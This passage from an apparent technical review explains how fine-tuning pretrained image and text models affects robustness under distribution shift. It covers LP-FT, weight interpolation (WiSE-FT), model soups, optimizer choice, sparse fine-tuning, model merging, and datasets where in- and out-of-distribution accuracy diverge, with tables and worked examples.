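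*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studies a setting where many clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data, and each then fine-tunes it on its own data. On DomainNet, models with more distorted features lost more accuracy on the clients' data as a whole, and LP-FT consistently did better than the other fine-tuning methods. The correlation between distortion and lost accuracy doesn't show that distortion caused the loss.

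### Damage without a new head

In the main benchmark of Hwang and colleagues, every model began fine-tuning with a working ImageNet classifier instead of a random head. In the theorem, a well-aligned head makes φ small and the lower bound close to zero. Yet the CLIP models pretrained on the largest datasets lost a great deal of OOD accuracy.

Feature distortion could still account for some of this. A classifier fitted to photographs is not ideal for cartoons or sketches, so fine-tuning on those would move the head and the features together. But the amount of damage depended on the pretraining data, and the theorem doesn't explain why a model that starts with better features should end up performing worse than one with worse features. Kumar and colleagues expected only that the gap between fine-tuning and linear probing would grow as features improved.

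A badly fitting head is probably not the only problem, since some methods improve OOD accuracy more than LP-FT does. On the ImageNet-only model in the same benchmark, Hwang and colleagues found that LP-FT improved OOD accuracy by 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.3 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.7 for linear probing. Two methods that discourage forgetting did better. Penalising changes to weights that mattered for the old task gained 2.8 points, and training the model to keep reproducing its old outputs gained 3.1. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights gained 3.6.

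Frozen features don't guarantee robustness either, as Andreassen's BiT models showed. Keeping features intact is only worthwhile if they are good, and the features of Yang and Park's weakest Pythia model were not.

### When LP-FT does not help

LP-FT assumes that the pretrained features are complete enough for a good head to exist. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a case where the correct answer is a sum of m + 1 features, and pretraining has learned m of them exactly but missed the other. Linear probing then gives the known features the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one. Once full fine-tuning starts to learn the missing feature, those weights must change again, and the known features change with them, so LP-FT only delays the distortion here.

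Their solution is to train the head much faster than the features. We can see why in the two-input model. If v learns ten times as fast as b₁, the preserved quantity becomes v² − 10b₁², and a run that starts from v = 0 ends at 0.96 instead of 0.79. If v learns a hundred times as fast, the run ends at 0.995. Boursier and Flammarion proved that, in the limit of an infinitely fast head and with the unused part of the network starting very small, the network learns the missing feature and leaves the others alone. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs and doesn't depend on m.

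This result concerns learning from few examples, since the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and it assumes that the features are orthogonal. The evidence from real networks is less favourable to this approach. When Kumar and colleagues made the head learn ten times as fast on Living-17, OOD accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.4%, but LP-FT reached 82.6%.

Very small fine-tuning sets are another difficulty. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a whole vision transformer on limited data often notably reduced performance, even with LP-FT. This finding is about accuracy on the new task, not accuracy under a further distribution shift.

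In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that LP-FT made a driving model more fragile. The model, TransFuser, plans a car's path from three cameras and a laser scanner, and had learned to drive in a simulator. They fine-tuned it on 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 frames of real driving from four cities. They then measured its sensitivity, which they define as how far the planned path moved when the test images were darkened or heavily compressed.

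After 1,000 frames of ordinary fine-tuning, sensitivity was 2.4 times its original level for darkened images and 3.4 times for compressed ones. With LP-FT, it was 1.96 and 1.60 times as high as with ordinary fine-tuning, and the increase appeared in all four cities. Sensitivity was still above its original level after 20,000 frames of ordinary fine-tuning. Over the same runs, the distance between the planned position and the human driver's position after two seconds fell from 8.0 to 1.4 metres, so a team tracking only that error would have seen steady improvement.

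Kumar and colleagues' argument for LP-FT depends on good features, and features learned in a simulator may be poor for real images, so the result doesn't clearly contradict it. But the result shows that LP-FT isn't a safe default for a team with little data and a model pretrained in a different domain. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the small dataset or the difference in domain was responsible.

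Sensitivity is also different from OOD accuracy. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a second driving model, ReCogDrive, with its image encoder frozen, and after 1,000 frames its sensitivity had halved. Replacing the camera image with plain grey changed its plans less than it had before fine-tuning, and the drop was larger than a change of seed would explain. Part of the apparent gain in robustness came from the model relying less on the camera.

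## Learning rate, training length and weight averaging

If fine-tuning reduces robustness by moving a model too far from its pretrained weights, the learning rate and the number of epochs should matter a great deal, since they largely determine how far it moves. For CLIP models, choosing these settings by validation accuracy can substantially reduce robustness.

CLIP is convenient for studying the question because it can classify images before any fine-tuning. Researchers write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and pass it through CLIP's text encoder. The resulting vectors serve as the head of a zero-shot model, which chooses the class whose vector best matches the image's features. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet starting from this head, which avoided the problem of a random head. They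 measured out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy as the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

### Similar ImageNet accuracy, different OOD accuracy

Two of their runs lasted 10 epochs each, with learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy and by up to 8 points in OOD accuracy.

Over a wider range, raising the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced OOD accuracy by 8 points, so a team that tunes on validation accuracy would keep raising the rate. Moderate changes to the number of epochs also altered OOD accuracy substantially, and the pattern was similar with stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes).

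The choice of which layers to train had a comparable effect. In the largest CLIP model, training every layer instead of only the head raised ImageNet accuracy from 85.2% to 86.2% but lowered OOD accuracy from 72.6% to 68.6%. The zero-shot model scored 76.6% on ImageNet and about 73.3% OOD.

Miller's CIFAR-10 experiments gave almost the opposite result, with even extreme learning rates only moving models along one line. But those networks started from random weights and had no extra robustness to lose. A zero-shot CLIP model starts far above the ImageNet line, and the hyperparameters affect how much of that advantage remains after fine-tuning.

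### Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues' remedy is to leave the fine-tuning as it is and average its result with the starting point. If θ₀ are the pretrained weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the new model has the weights

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α is between 0 and 1. Every weight gets the same α. The result is one ordinary network that costs no more to run than either parent, and trying another α requires no training. They call the method WiSE-FT.

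The table follows a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, from the zero-shot end to the fine-tuned end.

| α | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 61.9% | 49.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.2 | 76.4% | 68.7% | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.5% | 72.1% | 53.8% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 72.8% | 52.2% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 82.6% | 73.2% | 47.4% | 60.6% |
| 0.95 | 81.7% | 71.5% | 38.8% | 55.3% |
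| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 70.9% | 36.7% | 53.8% |

The models at α = 0.5 and α = 0.95 lie on the same straight path between the same two models. Both score 81.7% on ImageNet, so validation accuracy can't distinguish them, but they differ by 7.7 points under distribution shift and by 13.4 points on ImageNet-A.

The best α depends on the shift. It is 0.7 on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and between 0.25 and 0.3 on ImageNet-A. Choosing α by ImageNet accuracy gives a value of about 0.7 and an average OOD accuracy of 60.6%, 2.9 points below the best on the path and 6.8 above the fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. This came within about half a point of the best average OOD accuracy for both models.

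Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, measured against Andreassen's line, falls throughout, from 6.5 points for the zero-shot model to 1.9 at α = 0.5 and 0.5 for the fine-tuned model. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2, however, rises by 11 points before it starts to fall.

Averaging also helped where the zero-shot model was poor, so the gain can't come simply from mixing back in a model that does better under the shift. On the satellite images, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy in the worst region was 23.8%, and the fine-tuned model's was 46.0%. The average of their weights reached 49.5%, though in-distribution (ID) accuracy fell by 0.3 points. On the camera-trap photos, averaging raised OOD macro F1 from 39.9% to 46.1% and ID macro F1 from 52.1% to 55.8%.

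With some other pretrained models, α = 0.5 lowered ID accuracy. For ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP but trained on different image-caption pairs, ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.3% while OOD accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.4%. For a transformer pretrained on 300 million labelled images, ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.5 points and OOD accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

### Why a point in the middle can beat both ends

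The simplest case is one where fine-tuning changes only the head. The class scores are then a linear function of the weights being trained, so averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the two models' scores:

f(x; θ) = (1 − α) f(x; θ₀) + α f(x; θ₁)

An average like this helps when the models make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is right. For example, using invented scores for a sketch of a lemon, the zero-shot model might give "lemon" 5 and "tennis ball" 2, while the fine-tuned model gives "lemon" 3 and "tennis ball" 4. The averages are 4 for "lemon" and 3 for "tennis ball", so the combined model answers correctly. On an ordinary photo, the fine-tuned model might be the more confident one, and the combined model would then give its answer.

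Wortsman and colleagues checked both conditions. The two models often disagreed, with one of them correct. The zero-shot model had the larger margin (the gap between its top two scores) under shift, while the fine-tuned model had the larger margin on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot model's prediction more often on every shift except ImageNet-V2.

When fine-tuning changes every layer, the network is no longer linear in its weights, so averaging the weights is not guaranteed to work. But if fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, the scores change almost linearly along the path, and the same argument applies approximately. On ImageNet and all five shifts, accuracy at every α was at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of the two end accuracies. For ViT-B/16 at α = 0.5, the average of the end accuracies is 74.8% on ImageNet and 56.0%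 OOD, while the weight-averaged model reached 81.7% and 63.0%.

### When averaging fails

A small network shows how badly averaging can go wrong. Let r(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let

f(x) = a₁ r(w₁·x) + a₂ r(w₂·x)

Network A has w₁ = (1, 0), a₁ = 1, w₂ = (0, 1) and a₂ = −1, so it computes r(x₁) − r(x₂). Network B computes the same function with its two hidden units swapped. Averaging the two networks' weights gives a₁ = a₂ = 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input, even if A and B are both perfectly accurate.

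Networks trained separately from random weights behave similarly, but averaging the weights of two of them typically gives no better than chance accuracy. Fine-tuned models can usually be averaged without this problem because they start from the same weights and their hidden units still play roughly the same roles, so no loss barrier separates them.

An error barrier can still separate models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, as the two basins of BERT models showed. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged separately fine-tuned CLIP models and found a barrier mainly at high learning rates. With the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of 0.0001, the models ended far from the starting weights, and a high error barrier separated some of them.

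The method also needs a pretrained model with a working head for the task. With CLIP, the head can be built from class names. For other models, it can be trained as a linear probe, as it was in many of the soup experiments.

### Soups of several fine-tuned models

The 2022 study instead averaged the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings. This average is called a model soup. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times, choosing the learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs, label smoothing and data augmentation at random each time.

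Their main recipe, the greedy soup, uses only ID data:

1. Sort the models by accuracy on held-out images, which here were about 2% of the ImageNet training set.
2. Start with the best model.
3. Add the next model to the average, and keep it only if held-out accuracy doesn't fall.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

Of the 72 models, the greedy soup kept five.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
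|---|---|---|
| Most accurate single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second most accurate | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Average of all 72 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble of all 72 (averaged outputs) | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet and by four points under shift. A slightly different set of hyperparameters could easily have reversed their ImageNet ranking, and selecting by ImageNet accuracy would then have picked the model that is four points worse under shift. The soups depend less on this kind of chance. The average of all 72 models had lower ImageNet accuracy than the best single model, because some of the averaged models were poor, but it had the highest OOD accuracy in the table.

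A simple picture of the loss explains why averaging two fine-tuned models can help. Suppose that loss near a good solution c is the squared distance from c, and that two runs stop at c + e₁ and c + e₂, both at distance r. The loss halfway between them is

|(e₁ + e₂)/2|² = r²(1 + cos ψ)/2

where ψ is the angle between e₁ and e₂. If the two runs missed in the same direction, averaging gains nothing. If they missed at right angles, it halves the loss. Wortsman and colleagues measured a related angle, the one between the two runs' paths as seen from the pretrained weights. Pairs with a wider angle gained more from averaging, and varying the learning rate or augmentation as well as the seed allowed wider angles.

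They also derived an approximate condition for when a two-model soup does as well as an ensemble, which averages the models' outputs at twice the running cost:

L_soup − L_ens ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) × ( −d²L_soup/dα² + β² E[Var(Δf)] )

Here L is the loss, β is a scaling factor that calibrates the model's confidence, and Δf is the difference between the two models' class scores. The variance is taken over the classes, weighted by the soup's predicted probabilities. When the loss is bowl-shaped along the path, the first term is negative, which favours the soup. The second term always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the models agree or the soup is confident. The formula matched the measured differences well once the researchers excluded runs with a learning rate of 0.0001.

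Ensembles did slightly better than soups on ImageNet but worse on the distribution shifts. Soups helped less outside the CLIP family, including for a model pretrained on ImageNet-22k. On four text-classification tasks, the greedy soup beat the best single BERT or T5 model by at most 0.8 points, but these comparisons did not involve distribution shift.

### Trading robustness or wasting it

Hyperparameters seem to force a choice between ID and OOD accuracy, because a higher learning rate gains one and loses the other. The table of α values for ViT-B/16 suggests that the choice is real only over a short stretch:

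- From α = 0 to 0.4, ImageNet accuracy rises by 12.2 points and OOD accuracy by 5.4.
- From 0.4 to 0.7, ImageNet accuracy rises by 2.1 points and OOD accuracy falls by 2.9.
- From 0.7 to 1, ImageNet accuracy falls by 1.3 points and OOD accuracy by 6.8.

Raising accuracy on one kind of data lowers it on the other only in the middle range of α. Ordinary fine-tuning took this model to α = 1, where accuracy on both kinds was lower than at some smaller α. Much of the robustness was therefore lost without any gain in accuracy, and a team could recover it afterwards by interpolating between the two saved sets of weights.

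Wortsman and colleagues report that, once the data augmentation is fixed, interpolating between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights often traces a similar curve of OOD against ID accuracy, whatever the other hyperparameters were. The learning rate then mainly determines where along such a curve, or how far past its bend, a run stops. In the 2021 experiments, lowering the learning rate, training for fewer epochs and stopping early all gave models below the interpolation curve. So did penalising the squared distance from the pretrained weights, although this seems similar to weight averaging.

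Keeping a running average of the weights during training did reach the curve. At each step t this method updates

μₜ = βμₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

If the running average starts at the pretrained weights μ₀, those weights still make up a share β^T of it after T steps, so averaging is a form of weight interpolation with α = 1 − β^T. With β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, α is about 0.63. The decay rate β, usually a minor technical setting, therefore directly affects robustness.

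Many settings led to the same curve, but both the greedy soup and the average of all models lay beyond the interpolation curves of every individual model in the sweep. Interpolating the soups back towards the pretrained weights raised OOD accuracy further. The curve seems to be roughly the limit for a single run, at least with a given augmentation, and several runs together contain more usable information than the best one alone.

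This evidence comes from image classifiers pretrained on very large datasets, mainly CLIP. We can infer little from it about hyperparameters in models whose pretrained weights have no advantage under shift.

### Optimizers at similar ID accuracy

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is another routine choice. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights, so a weight with a large gradient moves further than one with a small gradient. Adaptive methods such as Adam rescale each step:

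θ ← θ − η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, and v is a running average of its square. If two weights have steady gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, SGD moves the first 100 times as far, and Adam moves both by about the same amount. A very large ε makes the divisor nearly constant and turns Adam back into SGD with momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps.

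Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) compared three versions of SGD with the adaptive methods Adam and RMSProp in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained over 20,000 models on ten datasets, usually with at least 200 hyperparameter settings for each optimizer and dataset, and limited ε so that Adam stayed adaptive. The table shows the average OOD accuracy of the ten models with the best ID validation accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets.

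| Dataset | What shifts | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Image style | 85.6% (1.2) | 82.4% (3.1) |
| Office-Home | Image style | 62.7% (1.0) | 60.1% (1.1) |
| DomainNet | Image style | 56.0% (4.1) | 55.7% (1.8) |
| Terra Incognita | Camera site | 44.7% (9.2) | 41.8% (7.7) |
| CivilComments | Group mentioned in a comment, worst group | 50.1% (1.9) | 33.1% (5.9) |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of handwritten digits | 93.1% (0.8) | 95.8% (0.4) |

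With this way of choosing models, a non-adaptive optimizer performed best on 11 of 12 tasks. Two datasets count as two tasks each because the researchers repeated them with another architecture. The advantage is large on CivilComments, where the model must detect toxic comments, and within the noise on DomainNet and Terra Incognita.

Naganuma and colleagues also compared models with similar ID accuracy by sorting them into bins ten points wide and averaging OOD accuracy within each bin. In the highest bin, SGD with momentum beat Adam on nine of the 12 tasks. The other three tasks used altered images of handwritten digits, including both versions of Colored MNIST, where a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses in the test data. Because the bins are so wide, differences in ID accuracy may explain part of the gap. The study also isn't purely about fine-tuning, since the Backgrounds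 Challenge networks learned ImageNet from scratch. It is reasonable evidence that the optimizer can matter at similar ID accuracy, but weaker evidence of how much it matters for any one pretrained model.

The relation between ID and OOD accuracy also varied with the dataset. On PACS, a set of photos, art, cartoons and sketches, OOD accuracy rose more steeply near the top of the ID range, which the study calls increasing returns. The ten SGD-with-momentum models with the best validation scores averaged 85.6% OOD, compared with 78.6% for all such models in the highest bin, so small gains in validation accuracy were worth pursuing. The relation was linear on DomainNet, while on CivilComments OOD accuracy flattened out as ID accuracy rose.

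### Training very few weights

Another way to stay near the pretrained model is to freeze nearly all of it. *SAFT* (Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues, 2024) trained only 0.1% of the weights of CLIP ViT-B/16, about 150,000 out of 150 million. It chose the weights whose loss gradient, averaged over the training examples, was largest in absolute value. It averaged before taking absolute values, so a weight that half the examples pushed up and half pushed down scored near zero. After each training step, it reset all the other weights to their pretrained values.

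They used 16 ImageNet images per class and averaged OOD accuracy over four shifts, leaving out ObjectNet.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.7% | 57.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.6% | 56.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 71.7% | 54.1% |
| LoRA | 72.7% | 60.5% |
| Weight interpolation | 73.9% | 60.6% |
| SAFT | 72.7% | 61.3% |

LoRA, a widely used method, adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network and here trained about 120,000 values. SAFT and LoRA tie on ImageNet and differ by 0.9 points OOD, a gap that could depend on the settings. Methods that keep the model close to its starting point beat full fine-tuning by a larger margin, four to five points under shift, and were also more accurate on ImageNet. With so few training images, training all 150 million weights probably overfits, so a team with a large dataset might see less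 ID benefit from staying close to the starting point.

Nguyen and colleagues mention that adding weight interpolation to SAFT gave no improvement in preliminary tests. That makes sense if both methods work by keeping the weights close to their pretrained values, because interpolation would then have little left to change. SAFT had higher OOD accuracy than LoRA on four of five language tasks.

### Merging in 2026

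Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, tested how much robustness merging can recover from two fine-tuned checkpoints. They downloaded CLIP ViT-B/32 and two versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet, and did no training themselves. OOD accuracy here is the average over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

Their search (BAS) starts with the two fine-tuned models and their average. For each of the three, it tries eight moves of different sizes towards or away from the pretrained weights, and keeps a move if it improves accuracy on a validation set. It then averages the three resulting models and repeats the process for all four with much smaller steps. The search tries 56 moves, and each requires only an evaluation.

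| Model | Validation data for the search | ImageNet | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | 63.3% | 47.2% |
| Fine-tuned, first | None | 78.2% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned, second | None | 78.4% | 41.9% |
| Average of the two | None | 79.0% | 43.6% |
| Model Stock | None | 79.7% | 48.9% |
| BAS | ImageNet | 79.5% | 47.5% |
| BAS | ImageNet-A | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| BAS | ImageNet-R | 71.3% | 51.4% |
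| BAS | ImageNet-Sketch | 77.2% | 51.9% |

Fine-tuning lowered these two models' OOD accuracy by nearly six points, and averaging them recovered about a third of the loss. Model Stock, an earlier method, calculates a separate interpolation between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights for each layer. It recovered the whole loss, added another 1.6 points, and had the best ImageNet accuracy in the table. Including the pretrained weights in the merge helped much more than averaging only the two fine-tuned models.

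The three highest OOD figures came from runs that used OOD labels. For each of those, Buades and Lisani used 20% of one shifted dataset for the search and tested the result on the remaining 80%, so the figures aren't comparable with those of methods that used only ImageNet. For a team without labelled OOD data, the relevant row is the one where the search used ImageNet, and there Model Stock did better on both measures.

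Some of the gain carried over to shifts not used in the search. On the two datasets left out of each search, BAS beat Model Stock by an average of 2.8 points after searching on ImageNet-A, 1.6 after ImageNet-R and 3.8 after ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet, BAS scored 2.5 points below Model Stock after searching on ImageNet-Sketch and 8.4 points below after searching on ImageNet-R, which also produced the lowest OOD average of the three searches. The experiment used one small CLIP model and two checkpoints, so it can't show how much these losses would vary across other fine-tuning runs.

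## Datasets where the linear trend weakens, disappears or reverses

Naganuma and colleagues found in their optimizer experiments that the relation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can steepen on one dataset and flatten on another. On some datasets the two are barely related, and on a few, higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy, so choosing by validation accuracy favours models that do worse on shifted data.

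### Tumour patches from an unseen hospital

Camelyon17-WILDS consists of small patches cut from tissue slides from breast-cancer patients. A model has to decide whether each patch contains any tumour. The OOD test patches come from a hospital that is not in the training data, and hospitals stain and scan their slides differently.

Miller and colleagues trained 461 models on this dataset for their 2021 study. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance level) to about 95%.

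They tried several ways of reducing the spread and recalculated the R² of the fitted line each time.

| Models in the plot | R², single runs | R², average of ten seeds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped at the best ID validation accuracy | Not reported | 0.77 |
| Stopped at the best accuracy on a separate OOD validation set | Not reported | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 0.05 | 0.14 |
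| Trained with random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging ten runs cuts the seed variance by a factor of ten. If seeds had caused most of the scatter, the averages should have fallen much closer to a line, but R² hardly changed. Much of the scatter must come from systematic differences between the models, such as architecture.

With ImageNet pretraining, ID accuracy was almost useless for predicting OOD accuracy, which is a problem for anyone who fine-tunes. Data augmentation helped most. Miller and colleagues randomly altered the colours of the training images to imitate differences between hospitals, which raised OOD accuracy considerably and reduced the spread, though large differences between single runs remained. All models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so it is unclear whether weaker models would follow the same line. The method also requires knowing in advance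 what will change at the new hospital.

Stopping training at the best ID validation accuracy raised R² to 0.77, but Miller and colleagues did not determine why. Perhaps OOD accuracy keeps changing after ID accuracy levels off, as it did in Lin and Heckel's MRI networks, and training to convergence therefore adds scatter.

The test set may also add to the scatter. The whole dataset comes from 50 slides, and only ten of them are from the test hospital. Patches from one slide look alike, so a model's errors probably come in clusters, as they did on the HANS templates.

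Miller and colleagues tested this idea on a simpler task, telling aeroplanes from cats. They picked k images per class and made altered copies until the test set had 10,000 images. The linear fit was very poor with k of 1 or 2, and R² improved from 0.66 to 0.94 as k rose to 100 or 500. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit much less, and even two distinct images per class gave an R² of 0.89. Repetitive test data can therefore produce this kind of scatter, but they didn't check how much of the scatter on Camelyon17 it explains.

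### Noisy photos and an easier camera-trap test

The trend can also break on a shift that looks simple. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. The linear fit has an R² of 0.99 for fog but only 0.44 for Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each pixel value. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels shifted together as they do in photographs, R² rose to 0.93. They couldn't explain why the corruptions all gave more regular trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

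Their remaining exception came from a change in how they measured ID accuracy. An earlier version of iWildCam-WILDS randomly split photos from the training cameras between the training set and the ID test set. These cameras take photos in bursts, so many ID test photos were near-copies of training photos taken seconds earlier or later. The later version splits the photos by date. Both versions measure OOD accuracy on cameras missing from the training set.

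With the random split, the fine-tuned models formed a nearly vertical line because their ID scores were all high while their OOD scores varied widely. The ID scores were presumably high because recognising a near-copy is easy. Miller and colleagues also changed the image resolution and some training settings between the two experiments, but they were confident that the split was the main cause. A team that splits its data carelessly could also lose the correlation, and a nearly perfect validation score is one warning sign.

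### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks to find out how common such exceptions are, in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They used nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, and 36 datasets grouped into ten tasks. Within most tasks, they fine-tuned on each dataset in turn and tested on all the others in that task, which gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They plotted each pair separately and saw four patterns.

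| Pattern | What a plot of OOD against ID accuracy shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | More accurate models ID are more accurate OOD | Office-Home: everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photos |
| Vertical line | ID accuracies are nearly equal and OOD accuracies differ | SVIRO: computer-generated images of rear seats in ten car models |
| Horizontal line | ID accuracies differ and OOD accuracy is low for every model | Terra Incognita: animal photos, for some pairs of camera sites |
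| Cloud | ID and OOD accuracy are hardly related | Terra Incognita, for other pairs of camera sites |

The pattern mostly depended on the task. Nearly all pairs in Office-Home and DomainNet gave a rising line, as did the satellite and camera-trap images from WILDS. Camelyon17 gave a vertical line, and PACS gave a mix of rising and vertical lines.

DeiT, the architecture with the lowest error overall, averaged 87% accuracy ID and 66% OOD on Office-Home, 99% and 78% on SVIRO, and 87% and 34% on Terra Incognita. Validation accuracy was equally high on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, so a team could not have used it to predict that OOD accuracy would be much lower on Terra Incognita.

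Wenzel and colleagues rejected the explanation that a vertical line appears because the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. They argued that, if so, the better networks should still perform best OOD, and the same ones should do so on every dataset. Instead, the order looked largely random from one dataset pair to the next.

They report that they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness", and higher ID accuracy did not systematically go with lower OOD accuracy in any of the 172 plots. They allow that trade-offs might exist but think them uncommon in test sets not chosen to be adversarial. They recommend maximising ID accuracy, which predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure they took on ID data. Its rank correlation with OOD accuracy averaged about 0.49 across the tasks, so even the best predictor was rather weak.

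### Falling trends within single models

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) disputed the claim that trade-offs between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance don't show up in practice. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, they argued that earlier studies had missed these trade-offs by looking at too narrow a selection of models.

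Their main experiment used Camelyon17 and started from ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer from random weights with ten different seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models. They plotted the models from each original network separately.

In nearly all ten plots, ID accuracy rose slightly and OOD accuracy fell as the last layer trained for more epochs. The retraining seed made little difference. The ten networks also differed in OOD accuracy, although their ID accuracies were similar.

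The range of ID accuracies in these plots was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of classifiers that were deliberately different from one another. They trained 24 last layers g₁ to g₂₄ at once on the same frozen features h and added a penalty for similarity:

L = L_classification + λ × Σ ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h)

The sum runs over all training images and all pairs of classifiers, and λ was 10. The gradient ∇g_i(h) is the direction in which changing the features increases classifier i's top score fastest. For a linear classifier, this is its weight vector for the predicted class. Two classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) use almost the same feature and have a dot product of 0.9, while two with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) use different features and have a dot product of 0. The penalty therefore pushes the classifiers to rely on different features.

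These 24,000 models covered a much wider range of accuracies, and the falling trend became obvious. In some plots, OOD accuracy increased with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell, so the model with the best OOD accuracy was somewhere in the middle of the ID accuracy range.

### How pooling models hides the trend

Teney and colleagues then showed how a study could miss this pattern. They plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs, with those from all ten original networks together. The result was a vertical line like the one in Wenzel and colleagues' plot.

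An invented example shows why. Suppose three networks start from different seeds, and we test each after 1, 5 and 10 epochs of retraining. Each cell gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy.

| Network | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.0% / 92% | 96.2% / 90% | 96.3% / 88% |
| B | 96.0% / 84% | 96.2% / 82% | 96.3% / 80% |
| C | 96.0% / 76% | 96.2% / 74% | 96.3% / 72% |

Within each network, ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of −0.98. The three models in the last column all have 96.3% ID accuracy, with OOD accuracies of 72%, 80% and 88%, so plotting only these models gives a vertical line that doesn't show the decline. Plotting all nine models together gives a correlation of only −0.24, because the differences between networks hide most of the trend.

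The trade-off may also matter less than the spread between networks. In the example, picking the last checkpoint by validation accuracy lowers OOD accuracy by four points, while ending up with network C instead of A lowers it by 16.

The design of Wenzel and colleagues' study made it likely to miss such trends. They trained each architecture with two learning rates and for either 10 or 100 epochs. They chose these settings because they included each architecture's best results in a preliminary sweep. They didn't repeat runs with different seeds, and they pooled all nine architectures in each plot. Teney and colleagues doubt that using varied architectures makes up for this, because different architectures often learn similar solutions.

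They make the same objection to Spawrious, a 2023 benchmark of images with spurious backgrounds. The Spawrious paper reported no positive or negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. But every method had been tuned for the highest ID accuracy, and all of them reached 98 to 99%, so the plot could cover only a narrow range of ID accuracy.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues repeated the test on five other datasets without the similarity penalty. They generally trained standard models with several common methods, including ordinary training, giving rare classes more weight, and mixup, which trains on blends of two examples. They used ten seeds throughout and recorded ID and OOD accuracy after every epoch.

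| Dataset | Task and shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Sort paper abstracts into 172 categories, tested on a different period | Clear trade-off across epochs and between methods |
| Waterbirds | Tell two kinds of bird apart, with the link between bird and background reversed | Inverse pattern, both with full fine-tuning and with linear probing |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments, scored on the worst group | Trade-off with full fine-tuning, very little with linear probing |
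| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female, tested on a different period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital, tested on a different period | Mostly positive |

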